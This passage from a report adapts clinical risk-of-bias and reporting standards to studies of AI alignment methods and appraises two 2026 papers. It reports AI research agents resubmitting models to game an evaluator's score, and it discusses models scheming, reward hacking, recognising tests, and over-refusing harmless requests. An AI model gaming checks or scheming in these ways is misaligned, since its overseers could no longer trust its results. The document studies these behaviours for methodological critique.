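ORPO's safety performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar data, while DPO's and PPO's held up better. A team that tested only on familiar prompts could have compared the methods fairly and still missed this drop.

The gap can be biased. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the reference answers for the unfamiliar safety tests, people reviewed and corrected those answers, and the same model did the grading. If its grading favored its own answers, all the methods would look worse on those tests and the gaps would be too large. This would affect the ranking of the methods less, because they were all compared with the same references.

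Evaluation awareness can affect either judgement. If it differs between the arms, it can create a false effect and belongs under measurement. If both models suspect a test on 40% of prompts, they may get equal scores, but both scores could poorly predict behaviour in use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by a fake-looking simulated environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task. If the real tasks are equally unusual, the second cause weakens the prediction less, because the model would probably be suspicious in use as well.

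### Should conflicts of interest be a sixth domain?

In 2013 Lisa Bero and Jonathan Sterne disagreed about whether Cochrane's tool should include a trial's funding source. Bero argued that studies had linked funding to biased results and that the tool's existing domains couldn't capture the link. Bero thought that leaving funding out assumed assessors could identify and perfectly measure every way a sponsor might influence a trial.

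Sterne replied that companies tend to employ experienced trialists who follow detailed procedures, and that there was little evidence that their trials used worse methods. The main problems were unpublished studies, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with. Sterne's main example was VIGOR, a trial funded by the drug company Merck that compared its painkiller rofecoxib with an older one, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had five times the risk of a heart attack (95% interval 1.7 to 14.5). The published paper suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. The published numbers already showed the higher risk, so rating them as biased would have been the wrong response.

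Later evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, and that standard risk-of-bias assessments couldn't explain the difference. Bero's theory predicts this result, but so does Sterne's, because those assessments wouldn't detect a weak comparison drug or an unpublished failure.

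Lundh and Hróbjartsson report that about 30 of 100 Cochrane reviews used the tool to rate funding anyway. They contrast two reviews of antidepressants. One found no substantial differences associated with industry funding and rated most of the evidence as moderately certain. The other rated all 131 of its trials at high risk of bias and the evidence as very uncertain. Funding was not the only reason for the difference, but a rating can't help readers choose between trials when it is the same for all of them.

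A separate judgement avoids this. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues describe a tool for making one in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Assessors decide whether there is "notable concern" about a trial's funders, its main academic researchers and the trial as a whole. They also record whether they had enough information to decide. Reviewers can then check whether the trials with notable concern give different results. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version and invites feedback.

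Developers who test their own alignment methods should get the same kind of separate judgement of conflicts of interest. A company may invent a method, pay for the study, supply the grader and sell the resulting model, which would justify notable concern at every level. If conflicts were a sixth domain, the worst-domain rule would put all such results at high risk, whether or not the company blinded its grader. A student with no financial stake in a new method would not count as conflicted just for wanting it to work, because Lundh and Hróbjartsson regard a researcher's hope for a particular result as a basic condition of research.

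Bero's objection still applies more strongly here than in medicine, because an assessor may have only the developer's paper, whereas a drug trial often has a protocol and a registry entry to compare the paper with. Notable concern should therefore affect how an assessor answers questions the paper leaves open. RoB 2 allows "probably yes" when an experienced trials unit doesn't describe its randomisation. On question 5.1, an assessor shouldn't give the same benefit of the doubt to a company that has money at stake and doesn't say how it chose its checkpoint.

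Appraising a single paper cannot reveal the tests that a developer ran and never published. Sterne made this point about the flu drug Tamiflu, arguing that it made little sense to call the published trials biased, but that a meta-analysis of them was biased because it almost certainly left out unpublished negative trials.

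## What should a paper on an alignment method have to report?

The checklist below sets out what authors would have to disclose for an assessor to answer the draft signalling questions. Like the questions, it is original to this report, and nobody has tested it. The numbers in the last column refer to those questions.

| Draft item | What the authors report | CONSORT item | What a reader can then judge |
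|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Where the plan is, when the team fixed it and what results existed by then | 2, 3 (almost unchanged) | Did the plan come before the results? (5.1) |
| 2. Main outcome | The behaviour, measure, cut-off, way of combining scores, and checkpoint | 14 (almost unchanged) | Could the team have picked this figure from several? (5.3) |
| 3. Changes | Each important departure from the plan, with its date and reason | 10 (almost unchanged) | Did the results prompt the change? (5.1) |
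| 4. Harms | How the team looked for harm, and all the harm it found in each arm | 15, 27 (almost unchanged) | Is the benefit worth the cost? |
| 5. Funding and conflicts | Who paid, what part they played, and what the authors stand to gain | 5 (almost unchanged) | Is there notable concern about conflicts of interest? |
| 6. Test prompts | Where the prompts came from and how the team selected them | 12a (rewritten) | What uses of the model does the result cover? |
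| 7. Training | Each arm's starting checkpoint, data, compute and tuning | 13, 24 (rewritten) | Did the arms differ only in the method? (1.1–1.3, 2.1) |
| 8. Who knew what | A table of roles and the information withheld from each | 20 (rewritten) | Could knowledge of the arms have affected the scores? (4.2, 4.4) |
| 9. Runs and outputs | How many runs the team planned and why, and what happened to them | 16a, 22 (rewritten) | Are results missing, and from which arm? (1.4, 3.1, 3.2) |
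| 10. Results | Results for each run and arm, and the difference with its interval | 26 (rewritten) | Could chance explain the difference? |
| 11. Access | What others can obtain, what the team withholds and why | 4 (rewritten) | Can anyone outside the team check the result? |
| 12. Versions | The exact version, settings and dates of use of every model | New | Did a model change during the study? (2.3) |
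| 13. Grader | Its version and full prompt, how the team handled refusals, and its agreement with people in each arm | New | Could grading errors explain the difference? (3.3, 4.3) |
| 14. Overlap | What the test material shares with the training material | New | Did the models train on the test? (2.2) |
| 15. Side effects | Results on behaviour that the method was not meant to change | New | Did the method make something else worse? |

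CONSORT's items on generating and concealing the random allocation sequence (17 to 19) have no counterpart in a paper on an alignment method, because both arms can start from the same checkpoint.

### What changes from CONSORT

Items 1 to 5 need little more than replacing "trial" with "study". For the invented deception study, the main outcome could be the share of 400 answers from the final checkpoint that the grader scores above 50 out of 100 for deceptiveness. That definition has to include the cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main evaluation with misalignment cut-offs from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed but the pattern before and after training stayed the same, though in another study the choice of cut-off could decide the result.

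The rewritten items mostly deal with the word "participants". A trial enrols patients, but an alignment team samples both prompts and training runs, usually with a different random seed for each run. The team needs to report how it chose the prompts and the runs, and how many of each it had. Under CONSORT, authors give the number of participants behind each result. An alignment paper that gave only the number of answers could appear to have a sample of thousands when it had studied only two models.

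Item 12 is necessary because a model's name may not identify it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for planning behavioural experiments on AI agents. Researchers using it would write "gpt-4-0125-preview", not just "GPT-4". They would also record when they used the model, because a provider can change its behaviour without renaming it. If the weights are public, they would identify the exact file and say whether they had compressed it.

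A paper should report the same details about the grader, plus its full prompt. Government AI evaluators from several countries recommend something similar in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The draft goes further and has authors report the grader's agreement with people separately for each arm.

Side effects have their own item because CONSORT's harms items rely partly on patients noticing problems, such as a rash, and a team can't rely on a model to report that it has become more willing to flatter users. The team has to test for such changes, and the paper should list the ones it tested for.

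An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows why items 14 and 15 belong together. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test, but when the researchers added a coding instruction resembling the original training data, the model gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The standard test missed this failure because it was too unlike the earlier training, which is the opposite problem from a leaked test prompt.

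### From patients to training runs

A flow diagram for an alignment study has to track both the models and their answers. Suppose the team repeats the deception study with ten training runs in each arm. The control arm gets ordinary training on the same data, and each finished model answers 400 prompts.

| Stage | New method | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs for tuning | 24 | 4 |
| **Runs started** | 10 | 10 |
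| Failed: training collapsed | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped: team called the model "unstable" | 2 | 0 |
| **Runs tested** | 6 | 10 |
| Answers produced | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Not scored: grader refused | 40 | 20 |
| **Answers scored** | 2,360 | 3,980 |
| Excluded: model refused the prompt | 360 | 180 |
| **Answers analysed** | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Deceptive answers | 240 (12%) | 760 (20%) |

Without the diagram, the paper might report only the last two rows, and a reader would not see that the method's 12% comes from six of ten runs, that the treated models refused prompts about three times as often, or that the team used six times as many pilot runs to tune its own method.

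The two dropped models finished training, so the team could still test them. If they deceived on 30% of prompts, the method's average across eight runs would be:

(6 × 12% + 2 × 30%) / 8 = 16.5%

The benefit would then shrink from 8 points to 3.5. The two collapsed runs left no usable model to test, but a developer would want to know that training failed in a fifth of the runs.

"Unstable" is too vague a reason for dropping a model. Hopewell and colleagues similarly write that in medicine, "protocol deviation" is not enough to justify excluding a patient, and that authors should say what the deviation was. An alignment team could report, for example, that it dropped any model that repeated itself in more than 5% of answers, and state whether it set that rule before seeing the deception scores.

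Some papers already report much of this information. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) accounts for 602 runs: 482 with one group of methods on smaller models, 40 with the same methods on 70-billion-parameter models, and 80 with another group of methods on smaller models. The smaller models had five seeds each, but the largest had only one because of the cost. Effects varied so much that the researchers' main measure was the percentage of runs in which training reduced misalignment. Readers could not calculate that percentage from a pooled count of answers. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how AI agents plan experiments, also specifies the groups of runs in which the researchers kept every seed.

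### A "who knew what" table for alignment

Lang and Stroup's table for blinded trials needs different rows here. The team in the deception study might fill it in like this:

| Role | What the team withheld | How | What they knew or could work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method developers (five employees) | The test prompts | The test writers kept them until training ended | Two had read an early draft of 30 prompts |
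| Test writers (three paid contractors) | How the method works | They saw only a definition of deception | They knew that the developer hoped to reduce deception |
| Model under test | That it was in a test | The prompts imitated ordinary use | It mentioned a possible test in 9% of treated answers and 4% of control answers |
| Grader (a language model) | Which model wrote each answer, and the expected result | The team removed labels and shuffled the answers | On harmless questions, it identified the treated model 70% of the time |
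| Human graders (two employees, checking 200 answers) | The same as for the language model | The same | One recognised the treated model's style |
| Analyst | Which arm had the new method | The arms had the codes X and Y | The higher refusal rate in one arm was a clue |

The row for the model under test has no close clinical equivalent, because patients usually know they are in a trial. An assessor can start on question 4.4 with the figures of 9% and 4%.

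The grader's 70% rate of correct guesses was measured on harmless questions because a correct guess on the deception test could mean that the method worked, just as a patient's correct guess about their treatment can reflect recovery. A correct guess on a question about cooking is more likely to come from the style of the answer. An assessor would therefore treat the blinding as imperfect, even though the team had removed every label.

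If the method developers had also written the prompts and analysed the results, the table would list all three roles in one row, with "nothing" in the column for withheld information.

### What "held-out", "blind" and similar labels leave out

A test set is "held-out" if the researchers kept it apart, usually from the training data. Papers differ in what they hold out and how much it differs from the rest of the data. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), held-out prompts contain "names absent from the injected sequences", but the surrounding sentences follow the same patterns as in training. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) holds out whole conditions, defined as "instruction changes excluded from subspace estimation". The holdout data in *ABD* (2026) are new examples "drawn from the same generating distribution" as the rest, whereas those in *Data-Prompt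 Co-Evolution* (2025) are "items we collected from real-world online communities". A good score on new names is much weaker evidence that a method generalises than a good score on material from another source.

Readers also can't tell from the label "held-out" whether the data was secret. In *ALRA* (2026), the held-out set for some tasks is "the public validation split", which other developers may have used for training. The AAIMES Network uses the same term for data "kept back from public release" so that nobody can train on it.

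The meaning of "blind" varies at least as much. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) uses "readers blind to condition" for language models that checked agents' code for cheating without knowing which experimental condition it came from. This use is close to the clinical sense. In *AuditBench* (2026), "blinded human teams use auditing tools to identify implanted behaviors", so the teams don't know what is wrong with the model. In *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of a controller for AI agents, the researchers "unblinded" a table of results and write that they never adjusted their criteria afterwards.

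*Gubernaut* also calls a grader "independent" because it belongs to a different family of models. That may reduce favouritism towards related models, but it doesn't make the evaluation independent of the researchers. Staufer and colleagues accept a company's own experts as independent reviewers "insofar as they were not involved in the evaluation beforehand". In both cases, a reader could wrongly take "independently evaluated" to mean that outsiders had done the work.

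"Red-teamed" is probably the least informative of these labels. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a US government definition of red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...", usually involving dedicated teams. But *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming in which participants "do not require expertise in adversarial testing". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recounts an exercise in which the red team creates the flaw. It "deliberately trains a language model with a hidden objective", which other teams then look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of agreement on the scope and structure of red teaming and on how to assess it.

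Standard definitions would face the same difficulty as a standard meaning of "double-blind". The team in the deception study could instead give the facts in a sentence or two:

| Label | What the authors could write instead |
|---|---|
| "Held-out prompts" | "Three contractors wrote 400 prompts. None copies a training prompt, but 60 describe the same situations." |
| "Blind grading" | "We hid which model wrote each answer. On harmless questions, the grader still identified the treated model 70% of the time." |
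| "Independent evaluation" | "An outside company ran the test. We paid it, and we read its report before publication." |
| "Red-teamed" | "Four security specialists spent 80 hours trying to make the model deceive them. They succeeded in 9 of 50 scenarios." |
| "Preregistered" | "We filed our plan with a public registry after 28 pilot runs and before the first main run." |

"Preregistered" is in the table because it too has several meanings. Vaccaro uses it for a public commitment made before data collection. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for dated files in the researchers' own project folder, and adds that "these are local records, not a third-party registry". This one-sentence explanation tells readers how much they have to trust the researchers' own records.

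### When the weights or prompts are secret

A developer may want to keep its weights and dangerous prompts private, and also its test set, because later models could train on a published one. But none of the 15 items requires releasing weights, and keeping prompts secret affects only a few of them. The developer could still publish its run counts, "who knew what" table, model versions, conflicts of interest and results for each arm.

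The AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators who keep their prompts secret explain how they created and validated the dataset, and publish descriptive data and possibly artificial examples. The deception team could report how many prompts concerned money, health or the model's own mistakes, who wrote them, and how often two people agreed that a prompt gave the model an opportunity to deceive.

The company could also measure the overlap between its training and test cases without revealing any text. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for transit kiosks, acknowledges that some held-out cases "still share structural templates with training cases". It reports how many training cases matched each of 149 test cases on a pair of features. Forty per cent of the test cases had no match and the median case had one, but about a tenth had 31 or more. An assessor would learn much more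 from figures like these than from the term "held-out", although the figures depend on which features the company chooses to compare.

A company could also commit to its secret files by publishing a hash of each one before the main runs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly gives a different code. If the company later shows the prompts to an inspector, the inspector can use the hashes to confirm that they are the originals. The inspector can't tell from the hashes whether the prompts were any good, or whether the company prepared several sets and revealed only the most favourable.

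Someone outside the company would still need to read the prompts to judge whether they measure deception. The inspector's statement in STREAM or the vetted access in ECAISA would allow that. For models available only through an online service, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats logs, prompts and metadata as the basis for reproducing a study. If the company gave an inspector the logs of every answer and score, the inspector could regrade a sample without the weights.

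### Can researchers write the plan first?

Planning matters more when experiments are easy to repeat. Vaccaro used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have supported almost any conclusion. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, as well as what they plan to do next.

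Vaid's study of how cheating spreads between AI agents shows that even a large study, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, can be planned in detail. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Vaid dated and explained any amendments made during an experiment, and states that the plan for pooling the results came after the experiments but before the first pooled analysis.

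The protocols are in Vaid's own project repository, so their dates are weaker evidence than a public registry's would be. Vaid also tested existing models and trained none, so each run needed much less computing power than in most alignment studies. But needing more computing power per run is a weak reason not to write down the analysis first, since writing the plan requires none.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) comes closer to an efficacy claim. The researchers studied why reasoning models interpret "some" and "or" too literally, and preregistered four remedies. Two of these, fine-tuning and preference optimisation on the model's own correct reasoning, were forms of training. None met the researchers' preset criteria, and the paper reports all four failures. If the researchers had not preregistered the remedies, they could have left them out and readers would not have known.

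Researchers can also change a planned design that turns out not to work. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned to review 200 failed conversations but found only 106 in their archive, so they reviewed them all. They also dropped one agent, under a rule they had set in advance, because it failed in none of 120 pilot conversations. They reported both changes as deviations in a single paragraph. *Explore or Confirm?* registered a limit on how often agents could repeat a measurement, then withdrew it before the main run because agents in trial runs got around it by proposing new candidates, most of which were useless.

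## How would two published alignment studies be judged?

In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Anthropic each published a large study of training meant to make models better aligned. This report's ratings, given below, are based on applying the draft questions to one result from each study. They are an illustration, not a verdict on the papers. No second rater checked them, and the draft has few fixed rules for turning answers into ratings.

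### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The treated model spent 95% of this training on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. The other 5% consisted of conversations written by a language model in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, the scoring system rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The baseline model was trained with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard tasks.

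The researchers then gave both models 53 tests built independently of the new training data. The treated model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The researchers also trained models to test whether the benefit carried over to unfamiliar settings. A model whose extra conversations were all about health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Another, whose extra conversations excluded health and science, still improved on health tests. In a separate run, the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten selected tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. The benefit therefore seems to come from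 the rewards and not from the conversations alone.

An average over 53 different outcomes is hard to assess as a single result, so the assessment below covers a test for scheming (covertly working against what developers or users want). The rate of misaligned behaviour on this test was 68.0% for the baseline and 39.4% for the treated model.

| Domain | Answers | Basis in the paper | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
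| 1. Comparability of the arms | 1.1 Yes. 1.2 Yes. 1.3 Not applicable. 1.4 **No information** | Both models had "the same prior" and equal compute (Section 3). Error bars cover test samples, not training runs. | Some concerns |
| 2. Departures from the stated method | 2.1 Probably no. 2.2 Probably no. 2.3 Probably no | Section 2 describes the added conversations. Other people built many of the tests, but the paper reports no search for overlapping prompts. | Low risk |
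| 3. Missing results | 3.1 Probably yes. 3.2 Not applicable. 3.3 **No information** | Appendix D gives refusal rates for each model, but no rule for counting refusals that the team had set in advance. | High risk |
| 4. Measurement | 4.1 Probably yes. 4.2 **No information**. 4.3 **No information**. 4.4 **No information** | The paper doesn't name the grader for this test. Section 5 accepts that evaluation awareness may have contributed. | Some concerns |
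| 5. Selection of the reported result | 5.1 **No information**. 5.2 Probably yes. 5.3 Yes | The team tested both models at the final training step. It reports two measures of scheming, which disagree. | Some concerns |
| **Overall** | | | **High risk** |

### Did the model scheme less or refuse more?

The treated model refused 37.4% of the prompts on the scheming test, compared with 27.3% for the baseline. On the prompts that neither model refused, their scores were almost identical, at 0.551 and 0.549 (higher is better).

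Those scores are hard to reconcile with the fall from 68.0% to 39.4%. If refusals counted as good behaviour, the rate of misaligned behaviour among the remaining answers would have fallen from 94% (68.0/72.7) to 63% (39.4/62.6), and the score should have risen. The scores and the percentages probably come from different measures or different sets of prompts, but the paper doesn't explain why they disagree.

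The comparison without refusals isn't clearly right either. If the treated model refuses the prompts that would have led the baseline to scheme, excluding those refusals hides a real benefit. A rater who considers refusal a good response to such prompts could reasonably choose "some concerns" for the third domain.

Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that refusals don't explain their results in general. On prompts that neither model refused, the treated model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tests measure the traits the team had trained, using new conversations of the same kind. On the other 13 tests, the average gain was 0.061.

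One of those 13 uses tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, such as impossible coding problems. The treated model's score rose from 0.145 to 0.364. It refused slightly less often than the baseline, so refusals can't explain the rise, and the result would get a better rating in the third domain. It would still raise concerns in the fifth, because the paper's last appendix has another measure of cheating on impossible coding tasks that hardly changed (49.7% and 47.3%).

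### Did the model recognise the test?

To see whether the treated model was just better at spotting tests, the team looked separately at the 16 tests built from real use of OpenAI's products. The treated model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 tests must therefore have been:

(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) / 37 ≈ 11.5 points

The gain was about three times as large on the tests that didn't use real data. Evaluation awareness could produce that pattern, but so could a difference in difficulty, since ordinary conversations may give a model fewer chances to misbehave and so leave less room for improvement. The gain on real data is good evidence that some of the benefit would carry over to ordinary use, but the paper doesn't say whether the scheming test was among the 16.

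The team also had another model monitor both models' reasoning and actions. The monitor distinguished good from bad behaviour on the scheming test more reliably for the treated model than for the baseline. This makes it less likely that the treated model had merely learned to hide its scheming. But a model can reason openly and still behave well because it suspects a test, so question 4.4 remains unanswered. A strict rater could treat this "no information" answer the way RoB 2 treats not knowing whether an outcome assessor was blinded, and rate this domain "high risk".

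The number of training runs is less worrying than it looks in the table. The run that rewarded general helpfulness performed much like the baseline, and both runs with restricted domains improved. One unusually good or bad run is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although the effect on any single test could still vary considerably between runs.

A different result from the same paper would fail in the first domain. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the bad behavior spread beyond it. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 for the trait-trained model and by 0.36 for the comparison model. But the comparison model had not had any reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning in general might explain the smaller drop.

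### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent the alignment methods. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and trained a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program, the evaluator, scored the trained model, and the agents used the score to plan their next attempt. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

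The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 has closed 80% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, and that mean is zero if any test fails to improve. An earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the best score for each failure:

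| Failure | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately "knows" to be false when pressured | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
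| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
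| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The result assessed here is the 82% for deception, in a model called Gemma-2-2B.

| Domain | Answers | Basis in the paper | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparability of the arms | 1.1 Yes. 1.2 No. 1.3 Not applicable. 1.4 Probably no | The baseline is the untrained model (Section 2.2). The winning method's description gives one random seed. | Some concerns |
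| 2. Departures from the stated method | 2.1 No. 2.2 Probably no. 2.3 Probably no | One monitor checked the code for test data, and another compared it with the written description (Section 3.2). | Low risk |
| 3. Missing results | 3.1 Probably yes. 3.2 Not applicable. 3.3 Probably yes | The agents' standard briefing states that refusing can't raise the score (Appendix B.2). | Low risk |
| 4. Measurement | 4.1 Yes. 4.2 **No information**. 4.3 Probably no. 4.4 **No information** | The model learned from its own answers, not a grader's. The paper doesn't name the grader for the deception tests. | Some concerns |
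| 5. Selection of the reported result | 5.1 No. 5.2 No. 5.3 Probably no | The tests and the formula came first, but 82% is the highest valid score from 163 methods (Sections 2.3 and 5.1). | Some concerns |
| **Overall** | | | **Some concerns** |

Only the treated model got extra training, so in principle any 30 minutes of training might have reduced deception. Another result in the paper makes this unlikely. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one model stages a conversation to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. A method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1 for deception, worse than the untrained model's 7.5.

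Careful raters could disagree on question 2.2. The agents never saw the test prompts, but they knew which tests they had to improve on. The three deception tests cover known facts, text continuations, and disinformation. The winning method trained the model on questions with added pressure, text completions, and false premises. According to its description, the method doesn't imitate any test item, so "probably no" seems fair. But a rater who counts prompts of a similar type as "close copies" would choose "some concerns".

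The paper's comparison with human researchers would get a worse rating. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure. The answer to question 1.3, on whether the team tuned both methods equally, is plainly "no". Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, but Anthropic's public summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, contrasts the 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with the 20% closed by people. The 85% averages several runs, apparently using the best method in each, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

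### Can repeated scoring fit a hidden test?

The study had two kinds of hidden data. The agents couldn't see the prompts in the tests they were optimising, but they got scores on them after every attempt. Each failure also had a held-out test, which the agents' briefing never named. Its data was stored under a separate user account, where only the evaluator could read it.

According to the paper, the evaluator returned the geometric mean, the share of the gap closed on each optimised test, and a pass or fail for general abilities. The list doesn't include a held-out test score, so the agents apparently couldn't tune their methods to that test by trial and error. The human researchers later used the held-out test to choose among the leading methods for the Petri audits and the trials on larger models, so it was no longer an untouched test for the chosen methods. They also checked the top-ranked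 method for each failure, selected without using held-out scores, and it beat the untrained model on the held-out test in all ten cases.

The 82% comes from the optimised tests, where repeated scoring can inflate the result through luck. Suppose the original model passes 50% of prompts on each of three 200-prompt tests, and all 163 methods truly raise this to 90%, closing 80% of the gap.

standard error for one test = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) / 0.5 ≈ 4.2 points

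standard error for the mean of three ≈ 4.2 / √3 ≈ 2.4 points

If 163 methods were equally good and scored independently, the best score would be about 2.7 standard errors too high, or 6 to 7 points. The real methods differed in quality and all faced the same prompts, so luck with the prompts probably added less than that. Chance differences between training runs could add more. Either way, luck can't account for most of an 82% improvement, so the fifth domain gets "some concerns". A rater judging whether the 82% figure itself is accurate could choose "high risk".

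Some agents tried to exploit this luck. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result.

Repeated scoring can also steer the agents towards methods that work only on one kind of test. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents scores from a single prompt injection test. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt injection tests. The agents hadn't seen any of the prompts, so hiding test data doesn't prevent this kind of fitting. The improvement on the first test may have been genuine, which makes this a problem of generalisation more than bias.

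The deception result may have the same weakness, because all three optimised tests come from one benchmark. In the Petri audits, where 1 is a perfect score, the winning method scored 5.7 for deception. The untrained model scored 7.5, so the method closed only about 28% of the gap. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, so the top method showed no visible benefit over it in the audits. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tests may have stopped being informative, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that progress continued too slowly to detect.

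Before training, each agent had to describe its method, reasons and data in a short paper without results, which the system then locked. This stopped the agent from inventing a new rationale after seeing the score, but it didn't solve the selection problem. With 163 such papers for deception, the researchers could still report whichever method scored best.

Repeating the whole search is a limited check because the reruns can fail in the same way. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes independent reruns that converged on the same strategies and failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents with shared weights and training data make correlated errors. In the deception study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and ran and judged the Petri audits, so a blind spot they share could go undetected at every stage.

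### Side effects and conflicts of interest

All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on a test of following explicit instructions, although Anthropic's summary says that the agents improved the target tests "without degrading capabilities". For deception, the drop was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The researchers rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance could explain, which with 200 prompts meant more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten is harder to dismiss, since ten independent coin tosses all come up tails about once in 1,000 tries. Some of the ten results share a starting model, though, so they aren't fully independent. The paper's wording changed from "preserving" general capability to "largely" preserving it in the later version.

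The deception agents also had no score for the other nine failures, which matters because fixing one failure can worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that training models to answer consistently generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. In separate experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues did score ten failures together, and over-refusal was the main side effect. The top version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.6.

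Both studies would get "notable concern" in the separate judgement on conflicts of interest. The first paper's eight authors all work at OpenAI, which also supplied the models and many of the tests. Two of the second paper's three authors have Anthropic affiliations, and Anthropic sells the models that did the research.

### What could the papers add cheaply?

Most of the gaps in the OpenAI paper concern facts the team already has. It could name the model it trained, state how many runs it made, and explain why its two measures of scheming disagree. It could also list all 53 results, including the three significant declines, which the text doesn't identify. Naming the graders would let readers check whether the same model scored the tests and gave the rewards in training. If so, the treated model might have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. For evaluation awareness, the team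 could search the reasoning it has already monitored and count how often each model mentions being tested.

For the Anthropic study, the researchers could state when they chose the rule for selecting methods and confirm that the agents received no held-out scores. A flow diagram would also help, because the method counts in the table above add up to 1,660, but the paper's total is 1,601.

The most useful addition would be to retrain the winning deception method with new seeds and score it on new prompts. The researchers used three training seeds for each human idea, and doing the same for this method would take about an hour and a half on one GPU. Training a control model on ordinary data would take another half hour.

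## Would researchers adopt such a standard, and could it be gamed?

CONSORT depends on journals to enforce it. Investigators who want doctors to take a trial seriously usually have to publish it in a journal, and an editor can send back a manuscript that doesn't say how the trial concealed its allocation. Navaie notes that CONSORT is voluntary, but that investigators have reason to comply because access to publication depends on it. Journals have only limited influence, however. Papers in journals that endorse CONSORT are more complete, but the ARRIVE checklist made little difference when nobody compared it with the manuscripts.

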